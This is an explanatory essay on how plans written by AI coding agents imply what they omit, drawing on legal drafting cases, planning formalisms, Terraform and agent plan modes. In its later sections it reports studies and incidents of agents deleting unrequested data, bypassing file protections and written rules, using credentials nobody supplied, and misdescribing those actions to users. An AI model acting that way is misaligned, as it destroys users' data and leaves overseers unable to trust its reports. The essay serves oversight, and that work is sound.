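The author can save the reviewer this detective work with a *completeness statement*, a sentence in the plan that tells her whether, and in what respect, its list is complete. There are four main choices:

| What the author writes after the list | What the reviewer may infer | What the author takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whatever the question, her expectations and the author's record support | The risk of misleading her without noticing |
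| "These are all the steps" | There are no other steps of the kind listed | A claim that is false if there is another such step |
| "Other steps may be needed" | The listed steps will happen, and others might | Very little, so she has to ask |
| "I will not delete the old database" | The assistant won't delete that database | A specific promise that she can check afterwards |

An author who says the list may leave out some steps is using *cancellation*, which means blocking an implicature, here that unlisted steps won't happen, without contradicting the rest of the message. Saying the list is complete turns that implicature into an explicit claim. But "all the steps" could still mean all the steps needed to get the new server running, so the author should also say what the list covers.

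Saying explicitly that a step will not happen avoids that problem but can raise others. For example, a reviewer who reads that the old database is safe may wonder whether the old logs are safe too.

None of the research described here tested these choices on reviewers. But lawyers have long declared that their lists are not exhaustive, and their disputes show how this can go wrong.

### "Including but not limited to"

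The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Land Bank of St. Paul v. Bismarck Lumber Co.* (1941) concerned $8.02 in sales tax on lumber and other building materials. Congress had exempted every federal land bank from state taxation, "including the capital and reserve or surplus therein and the income derived therefrom". North Dakota's highest court read the exemption as limited to the listed items, so the bank had to pay tax on its purchases. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "including" introduces examples of a general principle. It also noted that Congress had made an exception for real estate, which would have been unnecessary if the exemption covered only the listed items.

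Some legislatures have specified by law that a list introduced by "including" may be incomplete. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules of construction* for bankruptcy, "includes" and "including" are "not limiting". The Texas Legislature adds that using these words creates no presumption that unlisted items are excluded.

If "including" already leaves a list open, "but not limited to" may add nothing. Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language, takes this view on LawProse and calls the addition a "belt-and-suspenders approach". He says its purpose is not to overcome *expressio unius*, because readers should already presume that a list after "including" is incomplete.

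How a phrase differs from the wording around it can matter more than the phrase itself. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Raman and Meisler) describes a man who ran a poker club in a New York warehouse. The federal statute says gambling "includes but is not limited to" nine activities, and poker isn't among them. The appeals court still held that a poker business could break the law, partly because Congress had used "means" in the definitions on either side. An author can draw the same contrast in a plan by writing "the steps are" for a closed list and "the steps include" for an open one.

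### How an open list can still narrow

Even when everyone agrees that a list is open, its items can affect what else belongs on it. Courts disagree about whether "but not limited to" prevents this.

In *United States of America v. Willie D. West* (Baldock, 2012), a federal appeals court had to decide whether a Kansas park was a "playground". The statute required at least three separate pieces of apparatus for children's recreation, "including, but not limited to, sliding boards, swingsets, and teeterboards". The park had swings and two connected jungle gyms, which the court was willing to count as one. The third piece was a baseball field with its backstop. The defendant objected that a baseball field is nothing like a slide. The majority replied that "but not limited to" rules out the *ejusdem generis* canon, so the apparatus didn't have to resemble the examples.

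Judge Lucero agreed about the backstop but thought the majority had gone too far. He listed courts that had applied the canon despite the phrase, and warned that without guidance from the examples, even a toy truck might count as apparatus.

The phrase "including but not limited to" did little to help the drafter in *Shelby County State v. Van Diest Supply* (Wood, 2002). Van Diest had supplied goods on credit to Hennings, a farm supply company that went bankrupt. As security, it claimed "all inventory, including but not limited to" various farm chemicals and fertilizers "sold to Debtor by Van Diest". A bank that had also lent to Hennings argued that this covered only goods from Van Diest. Judge Wood found the wording ambiguous and ruled for the bank. She wrote that it would be "bizarre" to claim everything and then describe a small part of it in detail. Her most important reason was that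 other lenders had to rely on the document without knowing what the parties had discussed, and only Van Diest could have made the wording clear.

Garner and the contract specialist Ken Adams disagree about what this case proves. Garner had challenged readers to find a court that treated a list as exhaustive even though the drafter defined "including" as "including but not limited to". He says this case doesn't qualify because the court couldn't settle the phrase's meaning from the contract's language. Adams calls this hair-splitting in *An Update on “Including But Not Limited To”* (Adams Drafting). Garner is right that the court didn't treat the list as exhaustive, but Adams has the better practical point, since Van Diest wrote "all inventory" and didn't get all of it.

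Adams also gives clearer examples. A Kentucky court read "all farm machinery", followed by "including but not limited to" and "tractor, plow, and disc", as covering only those items and similar machinery. Adams Drafting's *Another Case Holding that “Including But Not Limited To” Is Restrictive* describes an insurance policy that excluded damage from "earth movement, including but not limited to earthquake, landslide, mudflow" and similar events. Construction of a light rail line had shifted the ground under the policyholder's building. The court confined the exclusion to natural causes, so the insurer wasn't exempt.

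Adams and Laster (2017), in *Nice Try*, recommend leaving out obvious examples. "Fruit, including oranges, lemons, and grapefruit" can lead a reader to think of citrus fruit only. "Fruit, including tomatoes" is useful because a reader might otherwise doubt that tomatoes count, and nobody will conclude that the writer meant only tomatoes. If a client insists on the obvious examples, they suggest "oranges, lemons, grapefruit, and other fruit, whether or not citrus".

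Their advice works well for plans. Suppose the assistant writes "remove unneeded data, including but not limited to temporary files and old logs". The reviewer learns that the assistant may remove other data, but the examples suggest that this data is also minor clutter. If the assistant means to remove the old database too, it should write "remove unneeded data, including the old database".

### When every plan has the phrase

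Adams and Laster argue that a court may reasonably decide that "but not limited to" means nothing, because drafters add it so routinely. Adams calls the automatic use of such phrases "robodrafting".

The same would happen to a disclaimer in every plan. Suppose that 100 plans in 1,000 have a harmful unlisted step. Authors who suspect a gap write "other steps may be needed", and this sentence appears in 80 of those 100 plans and 45 of the other 900. The figures are invented, but they show what the sentence can tell a reviewer:

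| How authors use the sentence | Risk when it appears | Risk when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| When they suspect a gap | 80 in 125, or 64% | 20 in 875, or 2.3% |
| In every plan | 100 in 1,000, or 10% | No such plans |

If every plan has the sentence, it can't help her decide which plans to search. If she takes it literally and assumes that anything might be missing, she also ignores useful evidence. When authors list most of their deletions, a plan that lists none is good evidence that the database will survive.

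The reader could dismiss the disclaimer as routine and keep trusting the list, as some courts do with "but not limited to". But then an author who suspects a gap can't use the same words to warn her. A routine disclaimer may also make authors less careful, because they can point to it whenever they forget a step.

### Formats that settle the question by rule

Some formats have a fixed rule for what a list omits, so readers don't have to guess what the author meant. The history of these formats begins with the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. To prove in logic that one person could telephone another, they needed a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts that could change, they might need as many as *mn* such premises. The database plan, with four steps and fifty facts about the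 two servers, could require 200 premises, nearly all stating that something stays the same.

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided the premises in STRIPS, a planning program they built at the Stanford Research Institute. A STRIPS action has preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. Everything else stays as it was. If *s* is the set of facts that are true before action *a*, the set afterwards is:

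*s*′ = (*s* − Delete(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*)

A simple STRIPS version of the database plan could look like this:

| Action | Must already be true | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy tables | Old database exists | New server has the tables | – |
| Compare row counts | New server has the tables | Counts checked | – |
| Repoint application | Counts checked | Application uses new server | Application uses old server |
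| Run tests | Application uses new server | Tests finished | – |

"Old database exists" never appears in the last column, so it is still true at the end. A reader can conclude this without assuming that the author is cooperative, but the table has to be accurate. If the copying tool removes the original tables and the first row doesn't list that, the program will wrongly calculate that they still exist.

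Raymond Reiter's *closed-world assumption*, from 1978, deals with what is true rather than what changes. Under this rule, any simple fact that doesn't follow from a database is false. An airline's timetable works this way, since travellers conclude that there is no direct flight between two cities if the timetable doesn't show one. For a database D and simple facts A, the rule is:

CWA(D) = D ∪ {¬A : A does not follow from D}

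Planning programs commonly apply this rule to their description of the starting situation. If the old server runs a job that deletes unused databases and nobody has recorded it, the program plans as if there were no such job, even though the job will still run.

The rule also fails when the author hasn't decided something. Suppose D contains only "the assistant will repair the missing rows or repeat the copy". Neither option follows from D, so the rule adds that the assistant will do neither, which contradicts D. The author therefore needs a way to mark a choice as open.

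### What "0 to destroy" guarantees

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, applies this kind of rule to real servers. Users describe the infrastructure they want in configuration files. The command "terraform plan" compares these files with the resources Terraform already manages and prints the changes needed, with a summary line such as "Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy."

The zero means Terraform doesn't plan to destroy any resource it manages under that configuration. This also rules out replacing one, because Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one destruction. To rely on the zero, the user should save the plan and apply the saved file. If she runs the apply command later without that file, Terraform makes a new plan, and its summary may be different.

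Terraform's users can also attach *provisioners*, which run scripts when Terraform creates or destroys a resource. HashiCorp warns in its documentation that Terraform can't include the scripts' effects in a plan, because a script can do anything. If creating the new server triggered a script that copied the tables and then deleted the old database, the plan's summary would still be "1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy".

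Terraform's plan summary counts resources, and people can lose data without losing any resources. Cutting a service's backup retention from thirty days to one counts as a change, even if the service then deletes 29 days of backups. The summary doesn't count databases set up by hand outside Terraform, or customer rows that leave the company.

Terraform does mark some gaps in its plans. If a value can't be determined until the work is under way, such as the new server's address, Terraform prints "(known after apply)". The reader can tell an unknown value from one that doesn't exist, which she can't do with the original database plan.

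### The database plan, rewritten

Suppose the company has learned what the assistant originally meant to do, and has told it to keep the old database and test with invented data. The assistant could now submit this:

> 1. Copy the tables to the new server, using an account that can only read the old database.
> 2. Compare row counts.
> 3. Point the application at the new server.
> 4. Run the tests with invented customer rows.
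>
> This list includes everything I or my tools will do that deletes customer data or sends it outside the company. It may leave out other effects, such as temporary files.
>
> I will not delete the old database, send customer rows to an outside service, or make a backup.
>
> I have not read the scheduled jobs on the old server, and one of them may delete unused databases.
>
> If I need another step that deletes customer data, sends it outside the company or changes the old server, I will stop and ask. I will list any other new steps when I finish.

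The first two negatives are true only because the assistant has changed what it will do. If it still meant to delete the database and share the rows, the plan would have to list both as steps.

| Matter | What the reviewer could conclude from the original | What she can conclude from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection | It will happen as usual | The same |
| Deletion by the assistant | None, which was wrong | None |
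| Deletion by a scheduled job | None, if she thought about it | Possible, so someone should check |
| Customer rows leaving | Nothing, because she didn't think about it | None will leave through this work |
| Backup | There will be one, which was wrong | There won't be one |
| Changed passwords | Probably none | Nothing certain, because the completeness statement doesn't cover them |

The last row shows a drawback of naming classes of effect. A reviewer now has less reason to infer that passwords won't be affected when the plan doesn't mention them, because the author has said that the list may omit other effects. If passwords matter to her, she can ask the author to add them to the completeness statement.

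The new version also lets her see that the company could end up with only the copy on the new server, because there will be no backup and a scheduled job may delete the old database once the application stops using it. She can ask the assistant to read the scheduled jobs before step 3, or to make a backup.

The original plan has 20 words and the new one has 142, which adds about half a minute of reading at 240 words a minute. A reviewer with forty plans to approve would need another twenty minutes. That is reasonable for plans that move customer data but too much for plans that restart a test server. For a restart, the author could write one sentence, such as "This restarts the test server and changes no stored data."

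### How a completeness statement fails

An author may declare a list complete without checking that it is. The original plan at least left the reviewer free to wonder about the scheduled jobs. If the author adds "Nothing else will happen on either server," she may consider the question settled, perhaps wrongly, and not search the author's script.

AI authors may be prone to such claims, since the trained assistants in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop often claimed product features they knew nothing about. An AI author that has learned that reviewers like the words "this list is complete" might add them without knowing whether they are true. The reviewer should ask what supports the claim. In the rewritten plan, the read-only account is good evidence that the copying tool won't delete the original tables, but nothing proves that customer data will stay inside the company. The assistant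 could block outside connections during the work, or claim only what it has checked.

Too many negatives can also hide the one that matters. Adams and Laster's advice about tomatoes applies here too, because a negative is most useful where the reader could reasonably have expected something else. Nobody expects a migration to change the logo, so the plan doesn't need to rule that out. It should say that there will be no backup, because the reviewer expected one, and that the old database won't be deleted, because some companies delete old databases after every migration.

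A company could require every plan to cover the same few kinds of effect, so that a missing answer stands out. Writers may then paste in last week's answers without thinking. Pasted answers are easier to spot if the plan must include a detail that changes each time, such as the name of the account the copying tool will use.

The classes can also leave something out. Suppose the assistant replaces every customer's phone number on the new server with a test value and forgets to restore them. It hasn't deleted anything in the ordinary sense, and no data has left the company, so the completeness statement is still true and the row counts will match. The author could add "or alters" after "deletes", but the next accident may be one that neither word covers.

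## Compare what was approved with what was done

Once the reviewer approves the rewritten plan, its four steps limit the assistant only if the assistant chooses to follow them or something checks its actions against them. In the coding agents described below, approval instead moves the agent from a stage in which it mostly reads to one in which it acts under general permissions.

### What happens in a plan mode

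A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a user. Several products have a *plan mode*, in which the agent studies a project and writes a plan before changing anything.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent can read files and run shell commands to explore while it plans. It can't edit files until the user approves the plan, except in some sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. When the agent presents its plan, the user can approve it and start auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions in her place; approve it and check each edit herself; or send the agent back to planning.

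Google's *Plan Mode* describes a similar arrangement in Gemini CLI. While planning, the agent can read and search, but it can write only plan files. The user can rewrite steps or add comments before approving the plan.

xAI's Grok Build is looser. xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that the mode restricts the agent's editing tools but not the shell, so a shell command can still write to a file. The restriction also doesn't cover subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts. A reviewer with an unapproved plan in front of her can't be sure that nothing has changed yet.

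| Product | While planning | Once the user lets it act |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reads, explores with shell commands and writes the plan | A second model checks its actions, or the user checks each edit |
| Gemini CLI | Reads, searches and writes plan files | Edits files with automatic or manual acceptance |
| Grok Build | Edits only the plan file with its editing tools, but can use the shell | Returns to the earlier permission setting, which may be "always approve" |
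| Codex | Reads, if the user chooses read-only mode | In the "Auto" preset, edits and runs commands in the working directory, and asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

In December 2025 the programmer Armin Ronacher examined how Claude Code produced plans, and reported in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* that a plan was a text file with no further structure. The built-in instructions told the agent to make it "concise enough to scan quickly" but detailed enough to carry out, and to include the paths of the critical files it would modify. Those instructions may have changed since. But a plan written to them describes how the agent will build something rather than what it will do to the user's system, and the requirement to be concise gives the agent a reason to leave out steps.

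### Approving a plan does not confine the agent to it

Anthropic, Google and xAI describe approval as a change of permission mode, and none says that the agent may take only the approved steps. Tabnine's *Plan mode*, which covers another coding agent, says that the agent makes changes only after approval, "following the approved plan", but a separate setting determines which actions need the user's permission.

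When auto mode isn't available in Claude Code, the first choice for approving a plan is "Yes, auto-accept edits", which lets the agent delete ordinary files in the working directory without asking. A user could choose it to approve a plan that only adds a file, and so also permit the agent to delete files the plan didn't mention.

Auto mode protects her better. By default, the second model blocks production migrations, irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. But Anthropic describes it as checking for dangerous kinds of action and for actions that go beyond the user's request, which differs from checking each action against a numbered list. It may therefore allow an unlisted action that looks harmless, or block one that is on the list. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous,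 so telling the agent "you can force-push" has no effect unless she also names the branch.

She can also state a limit, such as "don't delete the old database". The second model treats this as a reason to block deletions, but it looks for the limit in the conversation each time, so the limit is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a *deny rule* for a firm guarantee, since these rules apply in every mode. A database account without permission to delete anything would be firmer still, because it works whichever command the agent uses.

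Gemini CLI may use one model to write the plan and another to carry it out. With automatic model selection, Google uses a stronger model for planning by default and a faster one for the work. The second model then has to interpret the plan's omissions, just as the reviewer did. If the first model left out the deletion so that the database would be kept, the second might still treat deletion as ordinary cleanup. A reviewer who relies on why a step was left out should therefore check whether the model that wrote the plan will also carry it out.

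When Gemini CLI runs without a user present, it automatically approves the end of planning and switches to "YOLO mode", in which it acts without asking for permission. A log of such a run could show that the plan passed its approval stage even though no person had seen it.

### How often coding agents exceed a request

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested how often agents take unauthorised actions during harmless tasks. They call an action *overeager* if the user hasn't authorised it and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as a file of passwords. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

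The researchers designed 101 scenarios by hand, generated variants, and removed near-duplicates, which left 500 scenarios. Each contains traps, such as the file of login details. To check that the traps measured caution, they wrote cautious, moderate and overeager scripts for each scenario. They kept a scenario only if its overeager script set off every trap that its cautious script did and at least one more. They then made about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. For the three models they tried in all four products, the table gives the share of runs with at least one overeager action.

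| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The three permissive products range from 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, ranges from 0.2% to 4.5%. It also completed the most tasks, so its lower rates didn't come from doing less. The product mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6's rate, for example, was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

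The cause of the difference is less clear. For the tests, the researchers turned off the prompts that ask a user to confirm an action in all the products, including OpenHands, so something else in OpenHands may explain part of its low rate. The permissive products also ran without a protection that many users would have had.

The figures are probably somewhat high. A program classified runs as overeager or not, and human reviewers who rechecked 50 runs agreed with 19 of the 25 it had flagged. If the same share held across all flagged runs, 27.7% would become about 21%. The reviewers found no overeager runs that the program had missed, but they had seen its labels, which may have influenced them.

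These agents had a request but no approved plan, so the study shows that agents can exceed what a user asked for, but not how often they exceed a plan the user has approved.

### What a written limit changes

In a separate experiment with 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code each task twice, once with and once without a block of text headed "Scope of consent" that set out what the user was authorising. The two requests were otherwise identical.

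| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the scope statement | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The researchers take this as a warning about how to test agents. If the request spells out the limits, an agent can do well by matching its actions to that text, and the test no longer measures whether it can work out limits for itself. So the 0.0% doesn't mean GLM-4.6 would respect an unwritten limit.

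The effect that spoils the test could help the reviewer, because she wants the agent to stay within limits and may not mind why it does. But the effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the traps. In that set, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of runs with no stated limit and 11.8% with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues say that varying the other features diluted the effect. That variation would make the effect harder to detect, but it wouldn't by itself make the average effect smaller. The smaller difference is probably a better guide to varied work. The paired result also looks unstable, since the 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 fell to 6.6% when the researchers regenerated the scenarios.

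Explicit limits can also fail. In one run with OpenHands and GLM-4.6, the request specified what was out of scope, and a file in one of the folders was marked "do not delete". The agent decided that the folder was left over from temporary work and deleted the file anyway, along with a database script that the company had to keep for compliance.

### Whether agents follow their own steps

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan for each task and pass it to a generic executor. The executor was a loop in which the same model looked at the latest result and chose its next action. The model could read the plan, but nothing forced it to carry out the steps.

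The researchers report that only about 22% to 45% of runs kept the plan's structure on three sets of tasks (simulated housework, websites and software repairs), but their results include a lower figure, 12.1% for the model Gemma-4-26B on software repairs. On a fourth set, also about websites, 42% to 68% of runs kept the structure. The models kept to longer plans less often. In the housework tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

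A run passed the check if the program could match every listed step it was able to score to an action, in the listed order. The agent could do anything else in between. Applied to the database plan, this would give:

| What the assistant did | Kept the plan's structure? | Took an unlisted step? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied, compared, repointed, tested | Yes | No |
| Copied, compared, repointed, deleted the old database, tested | Yes | Yes |
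| Copied, repointed, tested | No | No |

The check therefore can't show how often unlisted steps occurred. It instead detects when a listed safeguard didn't happen. In the last row, the reviewer approved the plan partly because of the row counts, but nobody compared them.

It is also hard to decide whether a run has followed a plan. Two people judged 100 of the housework runs, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with each of them was similarly low, at 0.31 and 0.34. The percentages may therefore depend a good deal on what counts as carrying out a step.

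Oota and colleagues also built executors in which a program, rather than the model, controls how the plan unfolds. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the housework tasks rose from 48% to 84% with an executor that splits a task into parts and hands them out in turn. Another executor reached 92%, but it tried several plans and kept the best result. Such control can stop an agent from skipping a part of the plan, but it doesn't necessarily stop the agent from doing something extra while working on that part.

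### Temptations inside real sessions

Test scenarios often look artificial, and a model that notices may behave better than usual. To reduce this problem, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had a second AI model play the user, supply the results of the agent's commands, and steer the agent towards one of three temptations. Combining the 100 sessions with three temptations and three agents gave 900 audits.

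| Situation | Overeager response | How often, across the three agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | It uses the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |
| The user only asks questions | It changes files | 6% to 31% |
| The file it needs to edit is read-only | It gets around the protection | 87% to 94% |

Another model scored each audit for overreach from 1 to 10. The averages were low, at 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.53 for Kimi K3, and about seven in ten audits scored 1. Yet the same agents almost always override a locked file, so a reviewer can't learn much about a particular situation from an average over many.

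The agents may have taken the locked file for a fault to fix. Lim and Neo reran the scenario with a project rule that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek no longer got around the protection in any audit, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule as a "hard constraint" and then looked for ways around it.

This is stronger evidence for writing limits down than Qu and colleagues' main results, perhaps because the rule named the exact action that tempted the agents. By the same reasoning, "Do not delete the old database" should work better than "Stay within the plan", though nobody has compared them. The percentages don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary use, because the researchers set up the temptations. The command results were also simulated, and the model used for auditing and judging came from the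 same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Two deleted databases

Qu and colleagues mention two cases of real damage. In 2025 a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS during a migration. PocketOS also lost its backup, which was on the same storage volume. The company in the database example would have suffered a similar loss if it had kept both copies on the old server.

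The second case sounds much like the original database plan. But Qu and colleagues don't mention an approved plan in either case, and they cite the PocketOS deletion as one that ran without human confirmation. The cases are evidence that agents take destructive actions nobody requested, but they don't show that a reviewer read a plan and wrongly assumed that a deletion it didn't mention wouldn't happen.

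Developers have found similar behaviour in their own models. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied access tokens to a remote host to restart a stalled job. The user had asked it only to keep the job alive.

### Keep a record worth comparing

The reviewer can find out what happened under her own plan by comparing it with a log. Nobody has tested the procedure below on approved plans, but the studies above suggest what it should cover.

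She needs the exact text she approved, including any changes she made in the editor. Gemini CLI deletes plans after 30 days by default, and the damage from a missing database may take longer than that to appear. Google gives an example script that saves a copy elsewhere as soon as planning ends.

The log should begin when planning begins, because in a product like Grok Build the agent may already have changed files by the time the user sees the plan. It should also include the work of any subagents.

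A record of shell commands alone would be incomplete, since agents often have built-in tools for reading and editing files. Qu and colleagues recorded both kinds of action and compared the files before and after each run, but they note that their method would miss a change made through a remote service. For the migration, the reviewer would need logs from the two database servers and a record of outgoing network traffic. Comparing the servers before and after would also reveal a deletion by the scheduled job, which wouldn't appear among the assistant's own actions.

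She should work from the commands, not the agent's account of them. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, GPT-5.6 Terra tried to unlock a read-only file and failed. It found that someone had also marked the file as unchangeable, cleared that mark, and made its edit. It described each step as a routine repair, so anyone who read only the descriptions would have thought it was fixing a fault. It continued for another sixty messages without ever telling the user that it had removed a protection or put it back.

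### Sort the unlisted actions

The reviewer first matches the listed steps to the log and notes any that the assistant skipped, reordered or changed. If the assistant copied the tables with an account that could also delete them, it did step 1 without the safeguard that made that step acceptable.

Everything left over is unlisted. A migration can involve thousands of commands, so she should start with those that delete data, send it out, use credentials or change permissions. She then puts each action into one of three groups:

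1. **Necessary means.** The assistant could not have carried out a listed step without it, and it is a normal part of that step. The reviewer need do nothing, unless it surprised her, in which case the next plan should mention it.
2. **Disclosed change.** The assistant told her about it when it should have. She checks whether it needed her permission and got it, adds it to the record of what she approved, and looks at whether it affected any other step.
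3. **Undisclosed addition.** It was neither necessary nor disclosed. If the work is still running, she stops it. She then finds out what changed, reverses what she can, and asks the author to explain.

Under the rewritten plan, the assistant must ask first about the riskiest new steps, including any change to the old server, and can list the rest when it finishes. An invented log might give these results:

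| Unlisted action | Group | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a connection to the new server | Necessary means | Nothing |
| Copied one very large table in two parts, and listed this at the end | Disclosed change | Checks that no rows are missing where the parts meet |
| Asked to restart the old server, and restarted it after she agreed | Disclosed change | Adds the restart to the record |
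| Unlocked the application's settings file in order to repoint it, and did not report this | Undisclosed addition | Locks the file again and finds out who had locked it |
| Removed a user account from the old server, and listed this at the end | Undisclosed addition | Restores the account, because the assistant had promised to ask first |

The last row shows why timing matters. A report at the end is enough for a step she could accept either way, but it comes too late for one she might have refused. A remark buried in the log doesn't count as disclosure, because she had no reason to be reading the log when it was written.

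The hardest part is deciding which steps count as "necessary". In another of Qu and colleagues' runs, a user asked Claude Code to deploy a service to a test environment. The agent searched the command history for a database password, copied it into a settings file and completed the deployment. It might say that it needed the password, just as Terra might say that it needed to unlock the file. If every step used to complete a task counts as necessary, the first group will include the worst entries in the log.

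An action should never count as a necessary means of carrying out a listed step if it removes a protection, gets around a refusal or uses a credential that nobody supplied for the task. If the step can't go ahead without such an action, the plan was wrong about what the step involved, and the assistant should have stopped to say so.

People will still disagree about some entries, so two reviewers should sort the serious ones independently and discuss any differences. An AI monitor could suggest a group for each entry, though the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested for detecting unspecified behaviour missed a good deal of it.

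The counts are useful even when nothing has gone wrong. After several migrations, the reviewer will know how many harmful steps this author took and how many its plans had listed, which will help her judge the next omission. She can also use the results to set permissions. If an author keeps unlocking files, she can run its next job from an account that can't unlock them. For a deletion that nobody can undo, she should set such a limit before the work begins, because checking the log afterward won't restore the database.

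An undisclosed addition doesn't by itself reveal a motive, since the log could look the same whether the assistant was careless or hiding something.

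## Decide when the author is responsible for the reader's inference

Suppose the reviewer approved the original four-line plan, then found in the log that the assistant had deleted the old database. When she asks for an explanation, it replies, "I never said that was everything." The reply is true, but an author who says only true things can still be responsible for what a reader concludes from them.

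### What the defence proves

Grice noticed that speakers can withdraw an implicature without contradicting themselves, and he used this to separate what they imply from what they say. Blome-Tillmann (2008), in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*, sets out two versions of Grice's test:

1. An implicature is *explicitly* cancellable if the speaker can add "but I don't mean to imply that" and so drop the commitment.
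2. It is *contextually* cancellable if there is some situation in which the same words would not carry it.

The reviewer's belief that the old database would survive passes both tests. The assistant could have added "and then I will delete the old database" without contradicting any of its four lines. If the reviewer had asked only how the assistant would verify the copy, the same lines would not have implied that the old database would survive.

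In 2006 the philosopher Matthew Weiner argued that speakers can't explicitly cancel every implicature. In his example, Alice is sprawled across two seats on a crowded train. Sarah, who is standing, wonders aloud whether Alice could physically make room. If Sarah then adds that she doesn't mean Alice should move and is just curious, Alice will still hear a demand to move, made more rudely.

Blome-Tillmann accepts the example but thinks a weaker test still works. He imagines Sarah saying the same thing while testing a device that pins Alice to her seats. Alice takes the remark as a request to move, Sarah explains about the device, and the explanation cancels the implied request. He concludes that for every implicature there is some context in which it arises and the speaker can cancel it, though the speaker may not be in that context. *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable* (Colonna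 Dahlman, 2013) defends Grice's original claim. On her view, Weiner has shown only that a speaker can't cancel an implicature she doesn't intend to cancel, and Sarah didn't intend to because she was being sarcastic.

Plans can contain the same kind of empty cancellation. Suppose the assistant ends every plan with "other steps may be needed", knows that the reviewer has stopped reading that line, and counts on her not reading it. Because the assistant doesn't intend the line to change what she believes, it can't fairly claim to have warned her.

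### Cancelling beforehand and denying afterwards

The original plan didn't contain even that line. The assistant could have cancelled the implicature and didn't, which is a reason to blame it rather than excuse it. It says "I never said that was everything" only after the database is gone, and by then it is denying that it meant to imply anything.

Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, show how cancelling an implicature differs from denying it. Mary worries that her husband is having an affair and asks her friend Susy what she thinks. Susy replies that she saw him at the cinema with a woman, but doesn't mention that she knows the woman was his sister. Susy could have cancelled the implicature by saying so at once. If Mary finds out later and Susy protests that she never meant to suggest an affair, Mary is unlikely to believe her. An implicature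 is either cancellable or not, but deniability, how credibly a speaker can disown an implied message, varies in degree with the circumstances.

Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee argued in 2008 that people often speak indirectly so they can later deny what they meant. A driver who tells a police officer that it might be best "to take care of it here" is offering a bribe. A corrupt officer will understand the offer, but an honest one will find it hard to prove that it was a bribe. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp adds that a denial can work even when both people know what the speaker meant, because the speaker only needs another meaning they can pretend they intended.

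The assistant's denial is more credible if the reviewer asked a narrow question, or if the assistant's earlier plans never mentioned cleanup. The denial is much less credible if the log shows that the assistant scheduled the deletion before submitting the plan, or if the assistant listed deletions in all its other plans.

In some settings a speaker doesn't even need a credible denial. Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020) recall the case of Samuel Bronston in *Commitment and communication*. A lawyer asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had had one for about six months, but didn't mention that he had also had one himself. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not perjury, partly because it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and ask again. Bonalumi and colleagues treat courtrooms as a special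 case. A company that asks for a plan expects help, not the evasion a lawyer expects from a hostile witness, and a reviewer who had to question every author that way would hardly benefit from having plans.

### Whether people hold speakers to what they imply

Mazzarella and colleagues tested how people treat speakers whose information turns out to be false. In one of their four stories, you are about to give a presentation and the projector is missing. One colleague writes that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Another writes only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. You later learn that someone had misplaced the projector. You then choose which colleague to give a demeaning task and which to ask for advice about kindergartens.

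| Participants' choice | First experiment (41 people) | Repeat (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the demeaning task to the colleague who said it outright | 63% | 50% |
| Asked advice from the colleague who only implied it | 73% | 70% |

Only the figures in the bottom row differ significantly from an even split. People trusted the implying colleague more, but they didn't clearly punish the other colleague more.

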